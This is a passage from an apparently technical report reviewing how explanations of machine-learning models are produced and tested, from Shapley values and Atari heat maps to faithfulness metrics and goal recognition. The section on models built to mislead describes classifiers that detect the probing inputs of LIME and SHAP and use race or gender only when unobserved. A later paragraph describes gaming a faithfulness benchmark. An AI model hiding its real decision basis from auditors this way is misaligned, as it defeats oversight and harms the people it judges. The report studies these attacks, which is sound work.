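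Either set of scores can mislead someone who takes it for a description of the model. The zeros suggest that the corridor and the menu are irrelevant, but removing both would lower the score by 0.5. The Shapley values suggest that removing the menu alone would lower the score by 0.25, but it would make no difference. A model that added 0.25 for each of these two cues would have the same Shapley values, so the values cannot show whether the model uses "or" or "plus". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also acknowledges that integrated gradients leaves out the interactions between inputs and the logic the network uses.

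Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this into a general test. The test starts with all the functions the model might be, given its prediction for one input, and keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. They prove that gradients fail this test if all one knows is that the model is differentiable, because the slope at one point places almost no limit on how the function bends elsewhere. SHAP also fails for decision trees of unlimited depth.

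Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small, and SHAP becomes informative for shallow trees. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current explanations of single predictions are meaningless to an auditor. This is true for an auditor who receives one explanation and cannot run the model. An engineer who can run it thousands of times can learn more, but most of that information comes from the runs rather than the explanation.

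No row of the table contains a goal, a plan or a rejected action. The scores would be the same whether the visitor wanted lunch or was looking for a friend. Turning west is not one of the cues, so it gets no score. The formula contains no route to the lecture hall, so an attribution method cannot recover one. A large network might represent something like a plan internally, but attributions to its inputs would not reveal it. Researchers look for such plans by probing the network's activations.

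### Heat maps over Atari players

The three-cue predictor is easy to check because anyone can read its formula, but networks that play Atari games are harder to check. They learn from the screen image by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Researchers have often used heat maps to explain how these networks play. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure that blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. The procedure produces one map for the choice of action and another for the network's estimate of future reward.

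In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, known as a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. Heat maps are sometimes bright around the tunnel, but this doesn't establish that the network has learned to aim there. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on such heat maps from 11 papers. All 46 took bright areas as a sign of what the network was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were accompanied by further experiments. Some were almost impossible to test, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

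Atrey and colleagues restated such claims so that an experiment could contradict them: a certain object is bright on the map, so the network has learned to represent a certain concept, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then altered the game itself, using a version that lets researchers move objects and change the score. Moving the bricks produces a normal game screen with a different layout, whereas blurring a patch of pixels creates an image that the game would never display.

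For Breakout, they slid the wall sideways. If the network had learned a general concept of a tunnel, the bright area should have moved with the wall. Instead, the tunnel dimmed when the wall moved left and brightened when it moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle left as well nor mirroring the whole scene restored the original pattern. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which undermines the map as evidence that the network aims at tunnels in general. However, the experiment compared heat maps, not shots, so the network may still aim at tunnels in some positions.

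The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player, which suggested that the network used it to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward, typically because the player died early, but the score's brightness on the maps varied over time almost as it had before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27 for maps made by masking whole objects.

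Part of the original claim still holds after this test, since the number on the screen clearly affects play. But the map did not show what the network used the number for. The network may have linked particular scores to particular moves, or unfamiliar numbers may have disrupted it.

The last claim, based on watching the maps by eye, was that enemies become brighter as they approach because the network has learned to avoid them. Across the five enemies, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 in ordinary play. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlation stayed between −0.07 and 0.04.

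Annasamy and Sycara, whose work is also in the survey, made better use of heat maps by testing what the maps suggested. They suspected that a network playing Ms. Pac-Man had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The network ignored the pellet and made its usual moves, as it would if it had memorised positions. Atrey and colleagues recommend using heat maps to explore hypotheses and experiments to test them. They trained their own networks with one algorithm and tested two games, so their results do not show how often claims based on heat maps would fail with other algorithms or games.

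### Explaining a sequence of decisions

More recent research has tried to make these explanations more systematic. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes the use of heat maps as mainly exploratory, and tracks how the maps change during training. It cites earlier work in which the areas highlighted for game-playing networks gradually became more like the areas people look at as the networks' performance improved. That resemblance makes the maps more plausible, but a person and a network could respond to the same ghost for different reasons.

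Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier Shapley explanations of sequential decisions often failed to specify what they were explaining. They distinguish between an agent's behaviour, its outcomes, and predictions of those outcomes. In their example, a self-driving vehicle follows road signs that show the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right, although a left turn leads to an equally short route. The arrow explains why the vehicle turned right, but it has no effect on how far the vehicle travels. The vehicle ignores the distance on the sign, but that distance helps an observer predict how long the trip will take. A single heat map labelled "important for the decision" could hide these differences.

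The scores in this example also depend on how the method handles missing information. If the vehicle would choose at random without the arrow, the arrow gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0, which is accurate because the vehicle ignores distances. But the method that Beechey and colleagues prefer fills in missing information by averaging over the situations that the vehicle encounters. On this trip, "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow and "2 miles" with a left arrow, so either one is enough to identify the turn. The arrow and the distance then get 0.25 each, even though the vehicle never uses the distance. Body mass index received a score in Chen and colleagues' mortality model for the same reason, although the model did not use it.

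They accept this because the alternative, filling in each feature independently, can create impossible situations, and the network's response to those is hard to interpret. *ReShap* (2026) likewise warns that simply masking features can take a trained network outside the range of states it was trained on and make the attributions unreliable. Computation is another obstacle, and Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present a faster approximation in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, but a faster method does not settle how missing features should be treated.

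Heat maps are also hard to check because nobody has an independent record of a network's reasons. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, propose testing explanation methods on the Atari console itself, since every step of its operation is known. They rebuilt it in software that can supply gradients and matched the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on all 64 supported games. A researcher can now compute which byte of memory appears responsible for a pixel and compare the answer with the known mechanism. The gradients are approximations, however, because the console's yes-or-no operations have no slope. Maier and colleagues have not yet used the rebuilt console to rank explanation methods, and a method that worked on it could still fail on a network playing the game.

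### Models built to mislead

Several of these methods rely on the model's outputs for artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They started with classifiers that based decisions entirely on race or gender, then trained a separate program to distinguish real records from the altered ones that LIME and SHAP generate. This is often easy because the alterations produce unusual combinations of values. The finished system used race or gender for records it classified as real and a harmless feature for the rest.

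They tested it on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 American communities and about 1,000 loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack, using one harmless feature, removed race or gender from first place in the explanation. The last column shows how often the version built to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the original biased classifier.

| Data | Hidden feature | Attack on LIME | Attack on SHAP | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
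|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the original every time. In one defendant's case, the LIME score for race went from −0.42 to 0, while the score for an invented feature unrelated to race went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was harder to fool, partly because its scores must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features. With two harmless features, the attack on SHAP succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities.

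This shows that LIME and SHAP can give no sign that a model decides by race alone. Slack and colleagues designed these systems to deceive, so the result doesn't show that explanations of ordinary networks conceal the real reasons for their decisions. But a developer may not need to design a deceptive model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that the methods leave so many choices open that a company can usually find an explanation that a rejected loan applicant cannot contest.

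A designer could also rig a plan-based system, for example by raising the cost of a corridor to make one destination look unlikely. An auditor could find the altered number in the cost table, but would lose this advantage if they could see only the system's outputs.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models, and the replies

Rudin argues that explanations of a black box are unavoidably wrong, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that always gave the same answers as the model could be wrong about how the model reached them, because two models can reach the same answers using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk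 that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

She also objects that a heat map can show which part of a picture a network uses without showing how the network uses it. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same over a photograph of a dog.

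Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. This trade-off is the usual defence of black boxes. On records from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests the law could forbid black boxes in some high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

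Her claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. "Removing cue 3 alone lowers the score by 0.30" is exactly true of the three-cue predictor, though incomplete. An explanation can be partial without being false if it specifies which change it describes. Her objection does apply to the many attributions that people present as the reason for a decision.

A more serious difficulty is that some inputs have no meaningful features. The brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, unlike a person's age or number of arrests. Rudin restricts her strongest claim to structured data and accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, although she believes designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. The same difficulty affects plan-based goal recognition. The formulas in the previous section start from observations such as "she moved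 one square north". If the observations come from a camera, something, often a neural network, has to turn pixels into squares. The plan costs would then explain the inference from her movements to her goal, but not how the system decided that she had moved.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an approximate explanation can still be useful, just as simplified models are in science. It cites a study in which radiologists with heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions than the black-box system alone. The radiologists were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies found no benefit, or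 worse decisions. The punctuation example from Jacovi and Goldberg also shows that an explanation can improve people's performance while misrepresenting the model's computation. So although the radiology result is good evidence that heat maps can help doctors find lesions, it is weak evidence that the maps are faithful to the system's computation.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends a narrower use, in which explanations of single predictions suggest hypotheses that researchers then test, as in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment. An engineer could do the same with the navigation networks that may have learned that agents go up before they go right. A heat map that highlighted the first few steps of each path would be a reason to suspect this. The engineer could then test the network on equally short paths that reach the same destination but go right first. A sharp drop in accuracy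 on those paths would be evidence that the network had learned this pattern, whether or not the heat map had suggested it.

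## How to test whether an explanation is faithful

Trying the navigation network on paths that go right first would test one hypothesis about one network. To compare explanation methods, researchers need a way to score how well an explanation matches the computation it describes. They compute most of the proposed scores by changing the input and recording what happens to the output. In other tests, they change the model itself, or start from a model or dataset whose workings they already know.

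### Deleting what the explanation names

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for explanations that pick out part of the input, such as a few words of a film review. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives its answer when it sees the full input x, and let R be the part that the explanation picks out:

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

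Comprehensiveness tests whether the explanation includes everything the prediction needs. If it does, deleting R should lower the probability a lot, so a higher score is better. Sufficiency tests whether R alone is enough to produce the prediction. If it is, deleting everything else should barely change the probability, so a lower score is better, despite the name.

The three-cue predictor from the previous section gives the cafeteria a base score of 0.2. It adds 0.5 if the corridor (cue 1), the menu (cue 2) or both are present, and 0.3 if it is lunchtime (cue 3). With all three cues present, the score is 1.0.

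| Explanation | Score with these cues alone | Score without them | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cue 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Cues 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cues 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All three cues | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Sufficiency ranks "cue 1" above "cue 3", and comprehensiveness ranks them the other way round. The corridor alone raises the score most of the way to 1.0, but removing it does not change the score because the menu is still there. The two measures also rank the two explanations that name a pair of cues in opposite orders.

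An explanation that names every cue gets the best result on both tests but gives the user no useful information. Comparisons therefore make sense only between explanations of similar length. DeYoung and colleagues set the explanation length for each dataset to the average amount of text that human annotators had marked. For methods that rank every word, they also averaged the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words. Another score is the fraction of words a tester must delete before the model changes its answer. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the explanation that does best on that score may do worst on sufficiency.

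### Testing the numbers in an attribution

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the selection of features, whereas a feature attribution also gives each feature a number. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that tests those numbers:

Infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Here I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attribution scores, and φ · I is the drop in output that those scores predict for that change. The formula subtracts the actual drop, squares the difference, and averages over the changes the tester chose, so a lower result means the scores predict the actual drops more accurately.

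If the tester removes one cue at a time, the actual drops are 0, 0 and 0.3. The attribution that came from removing single cues matches these exactly, so its infidelity is zero. The Shapley values, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, wrongly predict a drop for each of the first two cues and have an infidelity of 0.042. If the tester instead removes every possible group of cues equally often, the Shapley values have the lower infidelity, 0.036 against 0.071. The single-cue attribution does worse here because it predicts no drop when the corridor and the menu are both removed.

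Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When the changes remove one feature at a time, the best possible attribution is the one obtained by removing features in the same way. With tiny changes, the best attribution approaches the gradient, and with a certain weighting of groups, it is the Shapley values. When the only change removes everything at once, any attribution with the right total gets a perfect score, including one that gives the menu 0.8 and the other cues nothing. We therefore can't use infidelity to determine which of the methods in the previous section is right, because the choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues regard this flexibility as useful, since a tester can choose changes that make sense for the data. For photographs, they suggest removing square patches, because scattered missing pixels hide little when their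 neighbours remain.

### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, break each such test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into one number. Comprehensiveness removes the cues the explanation names, and a large drop in the model's output counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency keeps only those cues, and a large drop counts against the explanation. Infidelity penalises the gap between the drop the explanation predicts and the actual drop, then averages the penalties.

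Faithfulness correlation, a related criterion, uses the correlation between predicted and actual drops in the score instead of infidelity's average error. Multiplying every attribution score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged but can make infidelity far worse. This difference should concern users who want to know how far the score would fall, but it may not concern those who only want to know which cue matters most.

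Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. Their example is a model with four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing a feature never raises the score. Three attributions of the same prediction get these results when the first test removes one feature at a time and the other two use the two highest-scoring features:

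| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion. The first predicts every single-feature drop perfectly, yet its top two features are the worst pair to keep and the worst pair to remove. Every number in the table is exact, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues attribute it to an ambiguity in the explanations. A user can take a highlighted word to mean that the prediction depends on it or that it is enough to produce the prediction, and requiring explanations to be accurate in general doesn't settle which meaning is intended.

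In their view, the intended use has to justify the choice. Their case study is the notice stating the principal reasons for a refusal, which lenders in the United States must send when they refuse someone credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

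Testing one factor at a time can leave relevant problems out of a lender's notice. If either of two problems triggers the same penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should simply use this test. They find that the purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone near the threshold for approval, but does not fully settle how to treat factors that interact.

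Their account explains the disagreement well but is less useful for resolving it. It also leaves a lender free to choose a test that makes its own notices look good. They respond that evaluators should publish their choices and the reasons for them, which at least gives an auditor something specific to dispute.

### Deletion and unfamiliar inputs

All three scores depend on how the model responds to altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Greying out parts of a photograph can lower a network's accuracy just because the picture looks unusual, so the drop doesn't prove that the removed pixels mattered.

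Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs in the ImageNet collection correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures evidently still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network couldn't use it.

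Hooker and colleagues' remedy, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), starts by computing an attribution for every training and test image. The tester replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. The further the accuracy falls, the better the attribution identified the informative pixels. The test takes a lot of computation, since Hooker's team generated 540 modified datasets from three image collections and trained five networks on each.

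Gradients, integrated gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random. Without retraining, the same methods had seemed to work. Two methods that compute attributions for several noisy copies of the image did much better than random choice. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores.

ROAR has a serious weakness as a test of faithfulness, because it scores a retrained network rather than the one the attribution describes. Suppose the east corridor and the menu always occur together in the training data, and a predictor uses the corridor but ignores the menu. "She turned into the east corridor" is then a faithful explanation. If a tester deletes the corridor cue and retrains, the new predictor learns to use the menu, accuracy hardly falls, and the explanation scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge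 that the model changes and that redundant features are a problem. They suggest removing increasing amounts of the input, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. In this example, that would show the cues are redundant, but not which one the original predictor used.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) improved ROAR results by blurring the finished heat maps. Blurring has no access to the network, so it cannot add information about how the network works. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, the blurred maps led to lower accuracy after retraining, which counts as a better result. This is probably because blurring joins scattered pixels into patches. The arrangement of removed pixels can affect accuracy even when their selection doesn't depend on the network. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks were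 71% accurate when half the pixels had been removed at random, but only 28% accurate when the missing half formed a single randomly placed rectangle.

This casts some doubt on the two methods that did well in the original experiment. Hooker and colleagues noticed that those methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the picture. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the regions they removed.

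Researchers have also tried to repair the deletion test. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called Eval-X, which trains one substitute network on images with half the pixels masked at random. The network learns to handle missing pixels, and the tester can use it for every explanation method. Another variant, ROAD, changes how the tester fills in deleted pixels, because a fixed replacement colour causes its own problems. Neither variant fully fixes the test. Eval-X still tests a substitute for the original network, and when Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

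A developer can also exploit the fact that altered inputs look unusual. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an added procedure that includes a detector for the kind of input the model is receiving. On reports of medical trials, it raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. The biased classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP relied on the same weakness.

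### Randomising the model

Another kind of test keeps the input the same and damages the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that explained the trained network should change substantially.

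When researchers destroyed parts of the network, maps from plain gradients changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers destroyed. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", even when the network is producing nonsense.

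Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the maps were still similar when compared without their plus and minus signs. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies an averaged slope by the input's difference from the baseline, so some of the picture appears in the map whatever the slopes are. In a later rerun with image models, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation near zero for integrated gradients once the last layer is randomized.

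In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set, but could only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. They compare the test to assigning random diagnoses to medical scans. If the explanations stay the same, they cannot be about the relationship between the scan and the diagnosis.

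A method that fails these checks is unsuitable for finding faults in a model. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the weights without identifying the pixels that carry the most information. A program that used the network's weights only to generate a random pattern would pass, since new weights would produce a new pattern. The plain gradient passed these checks but did worse than chance under ROAR.

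### Planting a known cause

Nobody has an independent record of a network's reasons, so researchers sometimes build a known cause into a model and check whether an explanation identifies it. Slack and colleagues did this with their biased classifiers.

The planted cause has to be in the model, which is harder to ensure when the model learns from data. To check ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated artificial records with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They fitted a linear model and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 features first. Without retraining, deleting those 12 quickly reduced accuracy, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the four informative features. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

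The drop without retraining may instead correctly reflect how the original model worked. In the researchers' formula, all 16 features can contain the same source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 features without a signal to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Such a model would depend on all 16. The researchers knew which features carried the signal in the data, but not necessarily which ones the fitted model used. Chen and colleagues' distinction between being true to the model and true to the data applies to tests of explanations as well as to the explanations.

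Researchers can also test a measure of faithfulness by applying it to explanations they know are unfaithful, as *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) does. The model's task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a program generates an explanation from the two sentences and the model's answer. To make the explanation unfaithful, the researchers give the program only one of these three inputs. A good measure should then give the explanation a lower score. This test can expose a bad measure, but because the case is so extreme, passing it is little evidence that a measure can detect subtler errors.

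### Three questions for plan-based systems

Most of these tests grew up around classifiers of text and images, but the same ideas apply to a system that reports a goal, a cost or a plan. Each case in the rest of the report faces three questions:

1. Does the variable that the explanation names enter the computation of the output?
2. Does changing that variable change the output as the explanation implies?
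3. Does the explanation predict behaviour in new situations?

A plan-based system can fail at the first question. Suppose the engineers who built the office recogniser found route planning too slow, so their program now ranks destinations by how much the visitor's straight-line distance to each has fallen. Users like to see a route, so the program then runs the planner once, for the winning destination, and draws the 50-metre route to the cafeteria with the caption "Chosen because this route involves no detour".

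The route exists and involves no detour, but the program chose the cafeteria before it computed the route, so the length of the detour played no part in the choice. The explanation is therefore post hoc, even though the system contains a real planner. Replaying the visitor's whole path to explain Masters and Sardina's last-position method would fail in the same way.

An engineer could discover the problem by reading the code or by closing a door on the program's map. Suppose the door is on the visitor's way to the cafeteria, and her best alternative is to walk 20 metres back to the entrance and take another route of 55 metres. A plan that includes the steps she has already taken is now 95 metres long, a 40-metre detour. If the other routes don't use that door, a recogniser that compared detours would rank the cafeteria last, behind the car park at 6 metres and the lecture hall at 18. The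 program with the shortcut still ranks it first, because closing a door doesn't change the straight-line distance. When every door is open, the two programs might agree so often that nobody would notice the shortcut.

Randomising the model would not expose the shortcut if the tester looked only at the explanation. Random corridor lengths in the map would make the planner draw a different route, so the display would pass the test. The tester also has to check whether the ranking changes.

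Designers can rule out this kind of failure in advance. DeYoung and colleagues describe text classifiers in which one part selects words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. They call such models inherently faithful because they know which words the second part used. A recogniser has a similar guarantee if it computes its probabilities only from the costs and priors it displays. The guarantee covers which values the system used but not how it used them. The part that selects the words could also encode the answer in its choice. If it picked a comma whenever a review was positive, the user would learn almost nothing from the highlighted comma about why the review was classified that way.

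The second question requires an intervention, and a planner has an advantage here. It has no training data, so it handles a map with a closed door the same way as any other valid map. An engineer can raise the penalty for taking the stairs from 15 metres to 40 and get the result that the system's own rules imply. The advantage disappears for any learned part, such as a network that estimates the penalties or locates the visitor in a camera image.

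Interventions on plans still need careful interpretation. Suppose a person has two equally short routes to the cafeteria, each by a different staircase, and the planner draws the one on the left. Closing the left staircase doesn't change the length of the shortest route, so the predicted probability that she is going to the cafeteria stays the same. The explanation "she can reach the cafeteria in 50 metres" passes the test, but "the left staircase is why the system chose the cafeteria" fails, even though the system may have used that staircase in its calculation.

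A tester can also check whether an explanation predicts behaviour in new situations, because it can fit the cases it came from and still be wrong elsewhere. For a recogniser, the tester could write down what the explanation implies for a building with a different layout before running the program there. The best test cases are those where rival explanations disagree. For example, a visitor who walks the same short route every day may be minimising distance or following a habit, and an observer could not tell which by watching the same walk on more days.

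Whether an explanation predicts behaviour has to be tested separately for the system and for the agent. "The recogniser favours destinations that involve small detours" may predict the recogniser's output on every map. Testing whether it also predicts the visitor's behaviour requires observing her, preferably after she has read a notice at the entrance saying that her usual corridor is closed. If she walks down it anyway, the explanation is still true of the model, even though it did not predict what she did.

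### Why user approval is not evidence

None of these tests measures whether people like the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* separates faithfulness from plausibility and from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. A survey can measure plausibility, and an experiment with users can measure utility, but neither examines the model's computation, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights showed.

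The explanation that looks most like a human reason is not always the one that best matches the model's response to deleting words. DeYoung and colleagues compared the words that each method ranked highest with the words that people had marked in film reviews. Attention weights, which a network uses to average its inputs, agreed best with people, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for a random ranking. On comprehensiveness, which measures the response to deletion, LIME scored highest at 0.19, against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for the random ranking. LIME had some advantage on this test because it also works by deleting words. The pattern does not hold on every dataset, since LIME agreed best with people on two of the seven.

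Hooker and colleagues make a similar point about heat maps. Under ROAR, simple averaging of maps over several noisy copies of an image did no better than a single map, and sometimes did worse. People often prefer the averaged maps because they look cleaner. ROAR is an imperfect test, but even without it, a cleaner appearance would not be evidence of accuracy.

The risk may be greater with plans, because a route drawn on a floor plan looks like a reason. The recogniser that compares detours and the one that measures straight lines could show the same route and caption on most days. Users surveyed on those days would rate both systems equally, although only one chose the cafeteria for the reason in the caption.

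## What people need besides the plan: studies with Sokoban observers and a rescue robot

Even if a plan-based recogniser prints every plan and every cost it computed, its users still have to find the part that answers their question. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) studied which parts people choose when they explain a goal themselves. The researchers showed 36 people unfinished games of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares. Some participants explained why a goal was likely, some explained why the other goals were not, and some did both. The researchers also analysed 132 predictions that commentators made during tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft.

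People often described what the player would do next. They also tended to single out one past action that revealed the goal, such as the player moving above a box, which it must do before pushing the box down. When asked why a goal was unlikely, Sokoban observers often named a step that counted against it, and some described what the player would have done if it had that goal.

### Choosing which step to cite

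Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, built a method that produces explanations of this kind. It relies on the *weight of evidence*, the logarithm of the ratio between an observation's likelihood under one goal and its likelihood under another:

W(A over B) = ln [ P(O | A) / P(O | B) ]

For the visitor in the open hall, the plan costs gave two steps north a likelihood of 0.881 under goal A, 0.500 under goal B and 0.018 under goal C. The weight in favour of A over B is ln(0.881 / 0.500), or about 0.57, and the weight in favour of A over C is 3.89. A weight of zero means the observation favours neither goal, and a negative weight means it favours the second.

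Adding the weight to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the posterior odds. If the observer first thought B was twice as likely as A, the logarithm of the prior odds is −0.69. The total is −0.13, so B is still slightly more likely even though the two steps favour A.

The method scores each move by the logarithm of the ratio between the two goals' probabilities after that move. It answers "why this goal?" with the highest-scoring move and "why not that one?" with the lowest-scoring move. For the second question, it also plans a route to the rejected goal from the position before that move and gives the first action of that route as what the agent would have done.

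In the paper's example, an agent on a grid takes seven steps right and one step up. The first four steps fit all three goals equally well. The next three count against goal 1, and the step up distinguishes goal 2 from goal 3. The last column of this table, which is not in the paper, shows the change from each score to the next.

| Move | Score for goal 2 over goal 1 | Added by this move |
|---|---|---|
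| Fifth, right | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sixth, right | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Seventh, right | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Eighth, up | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The method's answer to "why goal 2?" is the eighth move, because it has the highest score, 0.85. But that score includes evidence from all the agent's earlier moves. The eighth move added less evidence against goal 1 than any of the three moves before it. It mattered because it separated goal 2 from goal 3, for which the score is only 0.18. The formula treats the two goals being compared as equally likely before each move, which is true only until the first move that separates them. Whenever the evidence for a goal keeps growing, the latest move gets the highest score, however little it contributed.

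*A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025) fixes half of this problem. Its method weighs each goal against all the others together. As evidence against a goal, it cites the move that lowered the score most, but as evidence for a goal, it still cites the move with the highest score. In the paper's example, a car drives towards a supermarket, and the supermarket's scores over the last four moves are 0.22, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.64. The method cites the last move, which added 0.13, although the one before it added 0.25.

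Computing the scores requires only the recogniser's probabilities after each move. A neural network could also supply these, so this part of the explanation is post hoc and does not depend on a plan representation. Reporting what the agent would have done instead, however, requires a planner and a model of the available actions. Across eight test domains, the explanations added between 1.5 and 45% to the recogniser's running time, and planning the alternative action took at least 70% of that extra time.

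### Sokoban observers with and without explanations

Alshehri and colleagues first compared the method's choices with those of three graduate students, who marked the most important moves in 15 Sokoban scenarios. The choices matched fully in 11 scenarios for "why this goal?", in 14 for "why not that one?", and in 11 for the alternative action.

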